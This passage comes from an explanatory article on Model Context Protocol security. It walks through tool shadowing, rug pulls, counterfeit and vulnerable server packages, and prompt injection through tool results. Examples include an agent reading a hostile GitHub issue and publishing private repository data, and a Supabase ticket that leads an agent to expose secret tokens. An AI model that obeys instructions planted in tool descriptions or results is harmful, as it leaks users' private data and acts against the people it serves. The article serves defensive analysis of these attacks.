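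A host could instead look for definitions that mention another server's tools. A crude version of this check is unreliable because harmless descriptions often mention other tools. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions, it flagged nine, six of which only pointed to a sibling tool, such as a different one for reading files. A host knows which server each definition came from, so it could allow references within a server and question those between servers. That would have flagged Invariant's calculator. It would be less useful against a description that referred to email in general without naming a tool.

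### Separate contexts

Shadowing fails if the model that writes the email never reads the calculator's definition. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built a system on this principle for the third-party apps that chatbots supported before MCP. One of their examples amounts to shadowing, though they don't use the term. A user asks for the cheaper of two rides, and one ride-sharing app's instructions cause the model to inflate the other app's fare.

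IsolateGPT gives each app its own language model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use and passes each one the data it needs. The component that carries messages is ordinary software without a language model, so it cannot follow injected instructions. When one app needs another, the hub supplies a fixed format for the request and the reply, and relays both with the user's permission. For the two rides, the hub would get each fare separately and compare them in a context containing neither app.

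With this design, the calculator in the developer's task would receive a list of hours and return a number. Software can check that the reply is a number. The model that writes the email would see the total but not the calculator's description, so the description could not change the recipient.

Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT protected against the attacks between apps that they tried, and completed the same benchmark tasks as a version without isolation. Isolation added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of the queries in their performance tests. Apps can still work together, but the user has to consent at three points in each exchange or grant a standing permission. Free text is harder to handle than numbers, and Wu and colleagues ask users to screen it themselves because they know of no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions automatically. A developer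 could avoid these exchanges by running a separate agent for each server, but would then have to copy the total into the email by hand.

Wu and colleagues also assume that someone has vetted the descriptions of the installed apps, which IsolateGPT's hub reads when it plans a task. MCP does not guarantee such vetting. The example calculator came from a public registry, and a hostile description could still mislead the hub's planning model. Preference manipulation would be less of a problem, because the hub asks the user to choose when its plan includes several apps that could do the job.

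Invariant also recommended stricter boundaries between servers and rules on data flow, which can stop a harmful call even after the model has read the hostile text. Prefixes and counters leave every definition in the same context. Users of hosts that rely on them can get some of the benefit of isolation by connecting a server only for the tasks that need it. If the calculator were disconnected, its description could not redirect the contract. The task involving the working hours needs both the calculator and the mail server, so the developer would still be exposed in that case.

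## Why does approving a tool once not stop a rug pull?

A rug pull is a harmful change made to a tool after it has been approved. Suppose the developer reads the calculator's full definition before connecting it, finds only an explanation of how to add numbers, and approves it. A week later, the model reads whatever definition the server sends that day. The developer approved only the text they read, but the risk of each later call depends on the text and code in use at that time.

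Invariant Labs described the rug pull in its first notice on MCP and compared it to an older problem with the Python Package Index, a public catalogue of software, where attackers can upload a package and add harmful code later. The package attack requires new code to run on the victim's machine, but an attacker using MCP may only need to add a sentence to a tool's description.

### What can change after approval

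The most visible thing that can change is the tool definition. The server sends a new description or schema, the host passes it to the model, and the rug pull becomes tool poisoning or tool shadowing.

The server's code can also change while the tool's definition stays the same. The calculator might start keeping a copy of everything it receives. Shen and colleagues' entry on rug pulls includes back doors behind an unchanged interface, software components that become malicious, and a series of small changes that each look harmless.

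Finally, an attacker can replace a whole local server by changing the local configuration file, which lists the program the host launches for each local server.

Remote servers are more exposed to the first two kinds of change. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server controls its tool list at all times and can change it on a timer, without any action by the victim. The operator can change the code just as freely. A local package's code normally stays the same until someone installs an update. But that code also generates the tool definition, so the package's author can write it to change the definition later without an update.

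### Tools that turn hostile later

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) used a rug pull. The attackers' server offered one tool, which returned a random fact of the day and had a harmless one-line description on first launch. On the second launch, the server replaced that description with instructions that leaked the user's WhatsApp messages. Some hosts showed users the original description but did not notify them when it changed.

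The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but Cursor's dialog showed only an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting unless the user scrolled sideways. Invariant Labs notes that an attacker could activate the switch for only a few hours or for certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

A campaign in August 2026 used a similar delay. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called "productivity-suite" that formatted and summarised text. It counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began sending instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide the search from the user. A short security test would probably have ended before the instructions began.

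One GitHub account tried to spread the server by opening 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were open, and nobody had merged any through GitHub's own mechanism. Fogel confirmed the switch from the source code and with harmless test requests, but names no victims. An earlier case, the counterfeit postmark-mcp package, did gain users before an update made it copy their outgoing emails.

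The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. The switch in productivity-suite breaks that rule. The rule won't stop an attacker, but testers can check whether two clients with the same credentials receive the same list at the same moment.

### An approved name with a different command

Cursor's local configuration had a flaw of the third kind. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor read MCP settings from a file in the project folder, which collaborators often share. Cursor asked the user to approve each new server in that file, but tied the approval to the server's name. Anyone who could edit the file could keep the name and replace the command Cursor would run.

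Researchers at the security company Check Point started with a harmless command and waited for the user to approve it. They then replaced it with one that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and again whenever the user opened the project.

In the example deployment, an attacker who took over a fellow maintainer's account could do this to the calculator's entry in a shared configuration file, then read the contracts on the laptop directly, without prompt injection. A stranger who can only write issue reports could not carry out the attack, because it requires write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

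Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In tests by Charikov and colleagues, any change to the configuration, even an added space, then triggered a new prompt. The approval now depended on the content as well as the name.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts with one-click installation to show the exact launch command and get the user's consent before connecting a new local server. That rule would not have been enough here, because the command changed after the user had approved the server.

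### Pinning the calculator

With pinning, the host records the tool definition the user approved and refuses any definition that differs. It usually stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the definition. The same definition always gives the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, any change will, for all practical purposes, give a different one.

For the calculator, pinning would work like this:

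1. When the developer approves the tool, the host takes its name (`add`), its description ("Adds two numbers.") and its schema (two numbers, `a` and `b`). It writes them in a fixed order and format, so that a difference in spacing between fields does not count as a change.
2. The host computes the hash of this text and stores it with the server's identity.
3. A week later, the server sends the description "Adds two numbers. Totals above one million are rounded." The name and schema are the same as before.
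4. The host computes the hash again and finds that it differs from the stored one. It keeps the new definition away from the model and asks the developer to review it.

The new sentence is harmless, but the host would have found the same mismatch if the sentence had been an instruction for the model to read a contract. A hash can reveal a change but not whether the change is dangerous, so the host should also store the old text to show the developer exactly what is new.

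A pin protects only the parts of the definition that are hashed. According to *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), the scanner mcp-scan hashed only descriptions, and its developers later removed pinning altogether. Hashing only descriptions would have missed Kosman's attack through an argument's name if someone had added the argument after approval. The hash should also cover annotations, since a tool newly labelled "read-only" may no longer need confirmation.

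The host also has to compare the hashes before the definition enters the model's context. A check made only when the model calls the calculator would miss tool shadowing, because that attack can work even if the model never calls the calculator.

A matching definition hash still leaves several risks:

- **Changed code:** The calculator can keep the same definition while it starts saving its inputs or reading files on the laptop.
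- **Changed results:** It can return a false total, or add a hostile instruction to a correct one.
- **A definition that was malicious from the start:** If the developer approved a poisoned description, pinning preserves it.

Hashing the package as well would detect changed code in a local server, but it cannot replace the definition hash. The hostile instructions in productivity-suite were in its code from the beginning, so a package hash would have matched before and after the third call. The host normally cannot inspect the code running on a remote server.

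Another option is to test the tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that compares a tool's current answers with reference answers from when the user approved it. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only nine tasks with it, compared with 15 without it. An honest tool's answers can also change, and one tool that reported current conditions showed the maximum difference throughout the measurements. A calculator would be easier to test because its correct answers don't change, but a hostile one could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

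### What a signature proves

A pin has nothing to compare with when the developer first sees a tool, and it cannot show who made a later change. Digital signatures can help with both. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures and version numbers to MCP's tool definitions. The host would then reject any definition with an invalid signature. If the signature is valid but the version is new, the host would ask the user to approve the new definition. If the version is the same but the content has changed, the host would record possible tampering and ask for approval again.

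This would stop an attacker who took over the place where the calculator's definition was stored but did not have the publisher's key. A publisher who turned malicious, or an attacker who stole the key, could still sign a poisoned definition. The user would see a request to approve a new version, so the defence would again depend on someone reading the new text.

Changed code is harder for ETDI to detect. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial documents while still calling itself version 1.0. They propose that the signed definition include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. But the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing that contract, and its publisher could keep signing the same definition.

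Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested this limit with a validly signed tool for reading text from documents. A hidden routine saved data from earlier calls and added it to the next request to an outside service that the tool was allowed to use. The host checked the signature and accepted releases only from the publisher's known key, yet the tool leaked data in all three trials. Three trials are few, but the result is expected because the publisher had signed the hidden routine with the rest of the tool. Aun and colleagues propose running each call in fresh copies of the tool that receive only the data their destination is allowed to see, and they detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method.

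"Signed manifest" can also mean a signed record of each tool request, rather than a signed definition from the publisher, as in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026). Before a call runs, their system checks the record against the operator's policy, signs it with a time limit, verifies the signature and enters the record in a tamper-evident log. The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed or forbidden requests.

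Such a signature proves that a request passed the policy and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the calculator's definition is the one the developer approved. If a poisoned definition led the model to make a call that the policy allowed, the system would sign that call too. Jamshidi and colleagues also assume that the signing key is safe, and they leave insider attacks out of scope.

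### What the protocol requires and what hosts do

The July 2026 specification has no field for a version or hash in a tool definition. It only recommends that servers send change notices, even to clients that have subscribed, and these notices do not describe what changed in the list. It also recommends that clients show users the arguments of tool calls and keep logs, but its security advice on tools does not include telling users about a changed definition or asking for approval again.

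The new caching rules do not fill this gap. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a server states how many milliseconds a client may treat a tool list as fresh. Once that time runs out or a change notice arrives, the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. Like pinning, caching keeps the host using an earlier definition, but the server chooses for how long, and nothing requires the host to compare the old list with the new one.

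Clients don't have to follow the server's caching advice, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, and the official Python software kit marks lists as immediately stale by default. In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced the feature, McCaffrey (2026) considers the risk from a maliciously long caching period minimal because clients can ignore it. That is reasonable for a server that is always hostile, since a long period only delays its next change. The risk is greater if an attacker briefly controls an honest server, because a poisoned list with a one-month caching period could stay in some clients' caches long after the owner had fixed the server.

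Hosts can do more than the specification requires, but few seem to. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight products: three families of software kits, four hosts and mcp-scan. In the middle of a session, their test server removed a restriction from a file-reading tool and added an argument for a web address, without changing the tool's name or description.

Ameur and colleagues could determine how six products behave after a tool's schema changes, and none of the six asked for approval again. The official TypeScript and Python kits accepted the new schema without comparing it with the old one. Vercel's kit did the same by default, though it has an optional change detector. The source code of Visual Studio Code and the documentation of Claude Code indicate that both match approvals by tool name. Ameur and colleagues could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. Cursor's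 2025 fix covers changes to the launch configuration, but that doesn't show that Cursor also checks tool definitions. A host built on one of the kits can still add its own check.

### Would honest updates make users approve everything?

Willison argued in April 2025 that hosts could prevent these rug pulls by showing users the original descriptions and alerting them to any change. But honest servers change often, and users who see too many alerts will probably stop reading them.

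Ameur and colleagues measured how many questions different rules would produce. They compared successive versions in a sample of 604 releases of 39 public servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The counts cover changes to existing tools:

| When the host asks again | Questions | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Nothing new in the definition |
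| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| The schema may allow something it did not allow before (SchemaCaps) | 645 | New descriptions, and schemas that the check finds no broader |
| Old calls might no longer work | 617 | New descriptions, and 412 schema changes that allow something new |

SchemaCaps reduces approval requests partly by ignoring the 807 cases in which only a description or title changed, the kind of change an attacker would use for tool poisoning. Invariant's fact-of-the-day tool would have passed without a new approval. Ameur and colleagues state that their rule does not address injection through descriptions. It can help a host judge schema changes, but it cannot replace a pin on the whole definition.

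Some changes made without malicious intent also deserve attention. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands on the user's computer, added an argument that lets the model choose which command interpreter to use. Every old call still worked, but a user's earlier restrictions on commands might no longer have the same effect. At least 76 of the 580 schema changes that kept old calls valid added or widened an argument with similar power.

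Under the strictest rule, the third-party servers would have triggered 1,895 questions across 228 updates, compared with 109 across 337 updates for the official reference servers. One release often changes many tools. For example, a server for mobile devices added the same two arguments to 37 tools. If a host grouped all the changes in an update into one question, it would ask at most 565 times in this sample, though some of those questions would take longer to read.

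Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 approval requests in 21 months could lead users to approve without reading, though they did not test this with users. Instead of asking the user immediately whenever a hash differs, a host could keep showing the model the approved definition until a scanner or an administrator had checked the new one. It could also keep running the old package if the server is local. If the server is remote, some calls might fail because the schema had changed, but the new text would not reach the model. Legitimate security fixes would have to wait for the same review, so strict pinning works best where someone is responsible for reviewing updates quickly.

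## How do attackers get in through packages, registries and vulnerable software?

The operating system runs a local server as an ordinary program with the developer's own permissions, so a hostile one can do harm without deceiving the model. If the calculator's code contained a line that uploads the documents folder, neither a better-trained model nor a check on tool definitions would protect the contracts in it.

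In the example deployment, such code could arrive in several ways:

- The calculator's author could publish a malicious package, or add harmful code to an honest one in an update.
- An attacker could publish a counterfeit under the calculator's name or a similar one.
- An attacker could break into the registry that lists the calculator, or into a service that hosts it.
- An attacker could take over a software library that the calculator uses. The calculator's own code would stay the same, and its author might not notice.
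- The calculator, or the software that connects to it, could be honest but have a flaw that outsiders can exploit.

### The counterfeit mail server

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was a counterfeit of postmark-mcp, whose source code the email delivery service Postmark publishes on GitHub. Someone unconnected with the company copied that code and released it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

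According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the publisher. The publisher appeared to be a software engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects, so a quick look at their profile would have reassured users.

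The model called the sending tool with the recipient the user wanted, and the package added a second recipient afterwards. A confirmation dialog that displayed every argument would not have revealed the change. Checking the tool definition against a pinned copy would not have revealed it either, because the definition had not changed.

This was an attack in the wild. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also states that version 1.0.16 sent out email data. The number of victims is much less certain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation, and admits this is a guess. Koi's estimate is probably too high, because Paubox puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, barely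 more than Koi's figure for one week, and some of those were presumably harmless earlier versions.

Koi contacted the publisher, who deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but existing copies on users' machines could keep forwarding mail.

### One credential for 3,000 servers

If a hosting service runs the calculator, the program has no direct access to the developer's laptop, but a break-in at the service can affect all its customers. Smithery is a registry that also hosts servers for the people who submit them. In June 2025 researchers at GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found a way to take control of more than 3,000 applications there:

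1. Anyone could submit a server's code to Smithery, along with a settings file that named the folder to use when building it.
2. Smithery did not check that this folder belonged to the submitted project. The researchers named the folder above it, which turned out to be the home folder of the account that ran the builds.
3. The home folder contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used. The build system kept it there for access to Fly.io's store of finished builds.
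4. The same credential also controlled the machines. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and let the researchers run commands on them.

The researchers then recorded the traffic to one hosted server and found an API key (a password for software) in a client's request. A criminal could have collected keys from thousands of customers this way, or changed the servers' answers to include hostile instructions. GitGuardian says most MCP servers rely on long-lived keys, which a thief can use until someone replaces them.

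GitGuardian's researchers reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian reports no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

### Flaws in honest software

Some hosts could originally connect only to local servers. A small program called mcp-remote got round this by running on the user's computer and passing messages to a remote server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, that let a hostile remote server run commands on the user's computer. (A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability.)

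When mcp-remote connects to a server that requires a login, the server sends it the address of a login page. The vulnerable versions passed this address to the operating system to open without checking it. On Windows, PowerShell, a command interpreter, processed the address and ran any commands hidden in it. The attack could therefore succeed during the connection, before the model received any tool definitions.

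JFrog gained full control over the commands on Windows. On macOS and Linux it could start programs but had less control over what they did. An attacker on the same local network could alter the login address if the connection was unencrypted, so the attack could work even if the server was not malicious.

The flaw affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog published its report on 9 July 2025. That day, the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed exploitation as "none". Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* calls the case an attack that compromised 437,000 environments, but that figure appears to count downloads, and JFrog's report describes no victims.

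The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now forbids both mistakes. Clients must reject login addresses that are not ordinary web addresses, and they must not use a command interpreter to open a login address.

Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and automated workflows, had more serious problems. It can offer its workflows as tools over MCP, so it often runs as a server that other machines can reach. On 28 October 2026 IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for the project, disclosed four flaws, and The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) sets out their effects:

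| Flaw | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | No | Bypass the login |
| CVE-2026-110186 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Yes, with few privileges | Use Langflow's assistant to produce code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | Yes | Obtain sensitive information from poorly protected credentials |

All releases from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 have the flaws. Version 1.13.0, which came out six days before the disclosure, is the only fix.

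IBM says the code-execution flaw can be exploited through MCP "tool enumeration", the step in which a client asks for the list of tools. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains how an attacker might combine this flaw with the login bypass. Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default, gives the attacker a session with full privileges. The attacker then finds the workflow-editing tools, adds a component containing their own Python code, and has Langflow run it.

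The end of this chain is partly Trent's inference. A public module for Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, connects without credentials and lists a server's tools, but does not run code. Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default. It is unclear from IBM's bulletin whether older servers with automatic login turned off are safe.

As of early November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that attackers had exploited the two critical flaws. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed six other Langflow flaws in its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks through a further flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets people without an account run Python code. Attackers are therefore likely to try any old Langflow server left open to the internet.

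### The dispute over launch commands

Langflow was also one of the main examples in a dispute about how MCP starts local servers. MCP's software kit runs the launch command from the host's settings, such as one that starts the calculator's Python file. It then exchanges messages with the new program through that program's standard input and output, or "stdio".

The kit runs any command it receives. If the resulting program is not an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes this as a critical vulnerability in the protocol. Running the command does no harm when the developer wrote it, but many products let other people supply or change it.

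OX's researchers demonstrated several ways to do so:

- **Letta**, a platform for agents, offered only remote connections on its website, but its servers also accepted stdio settings. A logged-in researcher altered a request and ran commands on Letta's production machines.
- **Langflow** gave a session to anyone who asked and then accepted a launch command from them. OX found more than 915 Langflow installations on the public internet.
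- **Windsurf**, a code editor with an agent, could write to its own MCP settings. Hostile web content led the agent to add a new server, and Windsurf ran that server's command without asking the user.

Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, though OX ran commands on six live platforms in all. The Windsurf attack deceived a model, but only into changing the settings, and the attacker no longer needed the model once the command ran.

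OX proposed that the kit either limit users to commands that the product's developers had listed in advance, or refuse to run other commands unless the developers had turned on an option marked "unsafe". OX argues that one change to the kit would protect every product built on it, while its own reports to individual projects were slow to produce results. Its table of ten affected products lists only three as patched.

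Anthropic declined to change the design. In a reply to OX, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic also considers developers responsible for checking input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this fuller account comes from OX and that Anthropic had issued no public statement.

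Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain, whose software passes launch commands to the kit, said the responsibility lay with application authors. Cursor pointed out that its users must accept any edit to the settings file. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy also treats the launch as a matter of trust, since a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

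Anthropic is right that the launcher's job is to start programs, and a filter cannot easily separate safe commands from dangerous ones. Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. OX defeated this in one step by using a permitted program to start a forbidden one. Langflow's launcher had a list of dangerous environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026), the list omitted three variables that attackers without an account could use to run code.

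A list of approved program names in the kit could fail the way Flowise's did. OX's proposal is safer if each approved entry is a complete command, including its arguments. But every product's developers would have to write that list, so much of the responsibility would still fall on them, as Anthropic says it should.

OX has the better case on warnings. An option marked "unsafe" would not block an attack by itself, but it would warn developers that they were about to let strangers run programs. So many teams made this mistake that the existing documentation was evidently not enough.

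OX's figures of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations and 150 million downloads deserve caution. Cantina's analysis of the design places the risk in products that let a model, a user's input or a writable settings file influence the launch command. Download counts also include products that use the same kit but are not exposed in this way, such as a host that always starts the calculator with the command the developer typed.

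### How many public servers are vulnerable?

The largest measurement here of flaws in server code comes from Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, who work at the security company Trend Micro. They examined 19,077 public repositories of MCP server code, with data up to October 2025, and used language models for the first rounds of sorting:

| Step | Possible flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| A Gemini agent searched the code | 17,558 |
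| A second pass removed obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers drew a random sample | 2,287 |
| A Claude agent checked the sample | 438 |
| The researchers checked those by hand | 93 |

The 93 confirmed flaws make up 4.1% of the sample. About a quarter were SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Another 22.5% let an attacker run code, often because the server inserted outside text into a system command. A further 19% gave access to files outside the intended folder.

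Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain exploitable flaws. Their estimate treats the 4.1% as a share of repositories, but it is a share of reported flaws. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 reports that survived the second pass gives about 610 flaws, and some repositories have several, since the 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories. However, the checks could not recover flaws the first agent missed, and the Claude agent may have discarded some real ones. A few per cent is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the exact range is not reliable.

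The study also excluded servers whose only problem was a lack of authentication, a problem Oliveira and Fiser say most MCP servers have. Signs of AI-written code appeared in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with at least 20% overall. The 20% figure is a deliberately low estimate, so the real difference may be smaller.

These percentages describe accidental flaws in published code. They don't show how many people run each server or how many servers are malicious. There are individual cases of malicious servers, such as postmark-mcp and the "productivity-suite" server of August 2026, but we can't calculate a rate from them.

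### What would have stopped each case?

Registry vetting could have stopped postmark-mcp if npm had checked the publisher's right to the name. A single code review would have missed the malicious code because the early versions were harmless, so npm would also have had to review each update.

Few MCP registries are that strict. OX submitted a test server with a malicious design to 11 of them, and nine accepted it. UpGuard, a security company, estimates that 92% of the more than 3,500 servers on Smithery are unverified. It also warns that where names are case-sensitive, a stranger can register "hubspot" beside the genuine "HubSpot". GitHub's registry is much safer because it accepts only official servers, but UpGuard counted only about 57 there, so a developer who used no other registry would probably have to give up the third-party calculator.

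Provenance is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package. A host that required proof that the package was built from Postmark's own repository would have rejected the counterfeit postmark-mcp. A valid record alone would not be enough, because the impostor could have produced one for their own copy of the code. Provenance also doesn't protect against the flaws in mcp-remote and Langflow, which came from the genuine developers.

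Dependency locking records the exact version and hash of a package and of every library it uses. If an attacker took over one of the calculator's libraries, the harmful release would not reach the developer's laptop until someone updated the lock. Without a lock, an update can arrive unnoticed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that a launch command can be set to fetch the newest package at every start.

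Locking would have protected postmark-mcp users who stayed on version 1.0.15, but not anyone who first installed the package after the change. Locking mcp-remote to version 0.1.15 would keep the flaw in place even after the fix was available. Trent recommends locking exact versions and keeping an inventory of every server in use, so that an organisation can quickly find the machines that need an update.

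Sandboxing confines a program to the files and network connections it needs. The calculator needs neither, so a sandbox could keep it away from the contracts even if its code were hostile. Other servers are harder to confine. The counterfeit mail server needed to send mail, and the blind copy went out with the legitimate message. Docker recommends containers, a common form of sandbox, against flaws like the one in mcp-remote. A container would limit the damage to the laptop, provided the program that opens the login page also ran inside it. A sandbox around Langflow would protect the rest of the machine, but an attacker could still take the API keys and other credentials that Langflow often holds.

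Stopping the Smithery attack required a sandbox on the provider's side. If each build had run without access to the home folder, the researchers would not have found the credential. A credential that could only store builds would have limited the damage even after it leaked.

Seeing the full launch command helps users most when someone tries to add or replace a local server. If Windsurf had applied the protocol's consent rule for one-click installation to changes made by its agent, the user could have refused the new server. The command would have helped less with postmark-mcp, because it would have contained exactly the package name the user expected.

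Users also have to understand what they are approving. Zhao and colleagues describe a command that starts a server in a Docker container but gives the container access to the computer's entire disk. The server looks sandboxed to anyone who doesn't know what the extra arguments mean. Most hosts then start an approved server automatically every time they open, so one hasty approval can stay in effect for months.

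| Case | What it was | Most effective defence | Defence that would not have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Attack in the wild | A check on who owns the name, by the registry or through provenance | Showing the launch command |
| Smithery, June 2025 | Researchers' finding | Isolated builds and a credential with fewer powers | Locking versions on the user's computer |
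| mcp-remote, July 2025 | Researchers' finding | Updating to 0.1.16, with a sandbox to limit damage before then | Provenance |
| Langflow, October 2026 | Vendor disclosure, with no confirmed attacks by early November | Updating to 1.13.0 and keeping the server off the public internet | Provenance |
| Windsurf, 2026 | Researchers' finding | Approval of the full command before it runs | Locking the versions of existing servers |

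## What happens when an honest tool returns hostile data?

An attacker can also reach the developer through tool-result injection, by posting a report that contains instructions on the project's public page. The issue reader then passes those instructions to the agent along with the rest of the report. The attacker doesn't have to touch a package, a registry or a server, and the attack works even when the server has no flaw and its makers are honest.

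Injecting a tool result requires much less access than tool poisoning. The attacker only has to write text somewhere that a tool will read, and it then arrives in the middle of the task. To poison a tool definition, they have to run the server, alter it or take it over.

An attacker's text may pass through several systems before it reaches the agent. Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, describes an attack that Zenity Labs demonstrated on Cursor. Organisations often connect their support mailbox to Jira, a program for tracking work, so that each incoming email becomes a ticket. An attacker can therefore create a ticket just by sending an email. In the demonstration, a developer's agent used MCP to read a ticket containing instructions to look for a secret in the code repository and visit an outside website.

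### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal information. The host was Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4. The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker posted an issue on the public repository, with instructions for any agent that read it.
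2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues through the GitHub server and came to the attacker's.
4. The agent followed the instructions and used the same server to read the private repositories, which put their contents into its context.
5. The agent opened a pull request on the public repository and included the private information, where anyone could read it.

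The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "always allow" and stop watching. This was a single demonstration on a model from May 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

Every call was a normal use of the server, on repositories the user had given it access to. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching the server. GitHub can still reduce the damage. In August 2025, it announced a filter that checks tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, so an agent can't easily paste a password into a pull request (GitHub, 2025). The filter would probably not have helped Invariant's user, because a salary or a plan to move doesn't look like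 a credential.

### The Supabase case

Supabase provides databases for applications, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes and explains an attack in which the security company General Analysis showed that a support ticket could make the agent leak private data. The database held customers' support messages in one table and secret tokens for other services in another. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. One ticket contained instructions to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent followed them, the attacker could read the tokens in their own support conversation.

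The company's support staff could not have leaked the tokens this way. Weights & Biases explains that the database's access rules blocked them from that table, but the developer's agent used a more powerful account that the rules did not cover. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not "bypass" the rules, which stay in force, but acknowledges that the agent had higher privileges in this case. That is accurate, but the rules would not have protected the tokens from an agent with those privileges. Supabase also says that no customer has reported a data leak through MCP.

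In both cases, one server could read a stranger's text, read private data and write where the stranger could see it. Willison notes that most such attacks need a combination of servers. Isolating servers from one another, as IsolateGPT does with apps, would make an attack harder in the example deployment, where the issue reader, the file server and the mail server each have one of these abilities. It would do little against an attack that uses only the GitHub server.

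### Why checks on the server miss the attack

Suppose the developer has read the issue reader's full definition, pinned it, checked the publisher's signature and locked the package version. When the hostile report arrives, all these checks correctly pass, because neither the definition nor the package has changed. The hostile text did not exist when the developer approved the tool, and it arrives in a field that is meant to contain text from strangers.

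Extending the same checks to results would not help. The developer cannot pin the results, because the tool fetches reports that nobody has seen before. A signature on each result would prove only that the issue reader sent the report, which is also true of a hostile report.

The host can still use a tool's definition to identify which results need care. The issue reader's developers have no reason to lie in its annotations, so the host could rely on the annotation that marks tools as dealing with outside systems, and treat every report the issue reader returns as untrusted.

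### How often do current models obey?

The usual test method comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. An agent gets a legitimate task, its tools return data containing an injected instruction, and software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacks are fixed or adapt to the model, and which safeguards are on.

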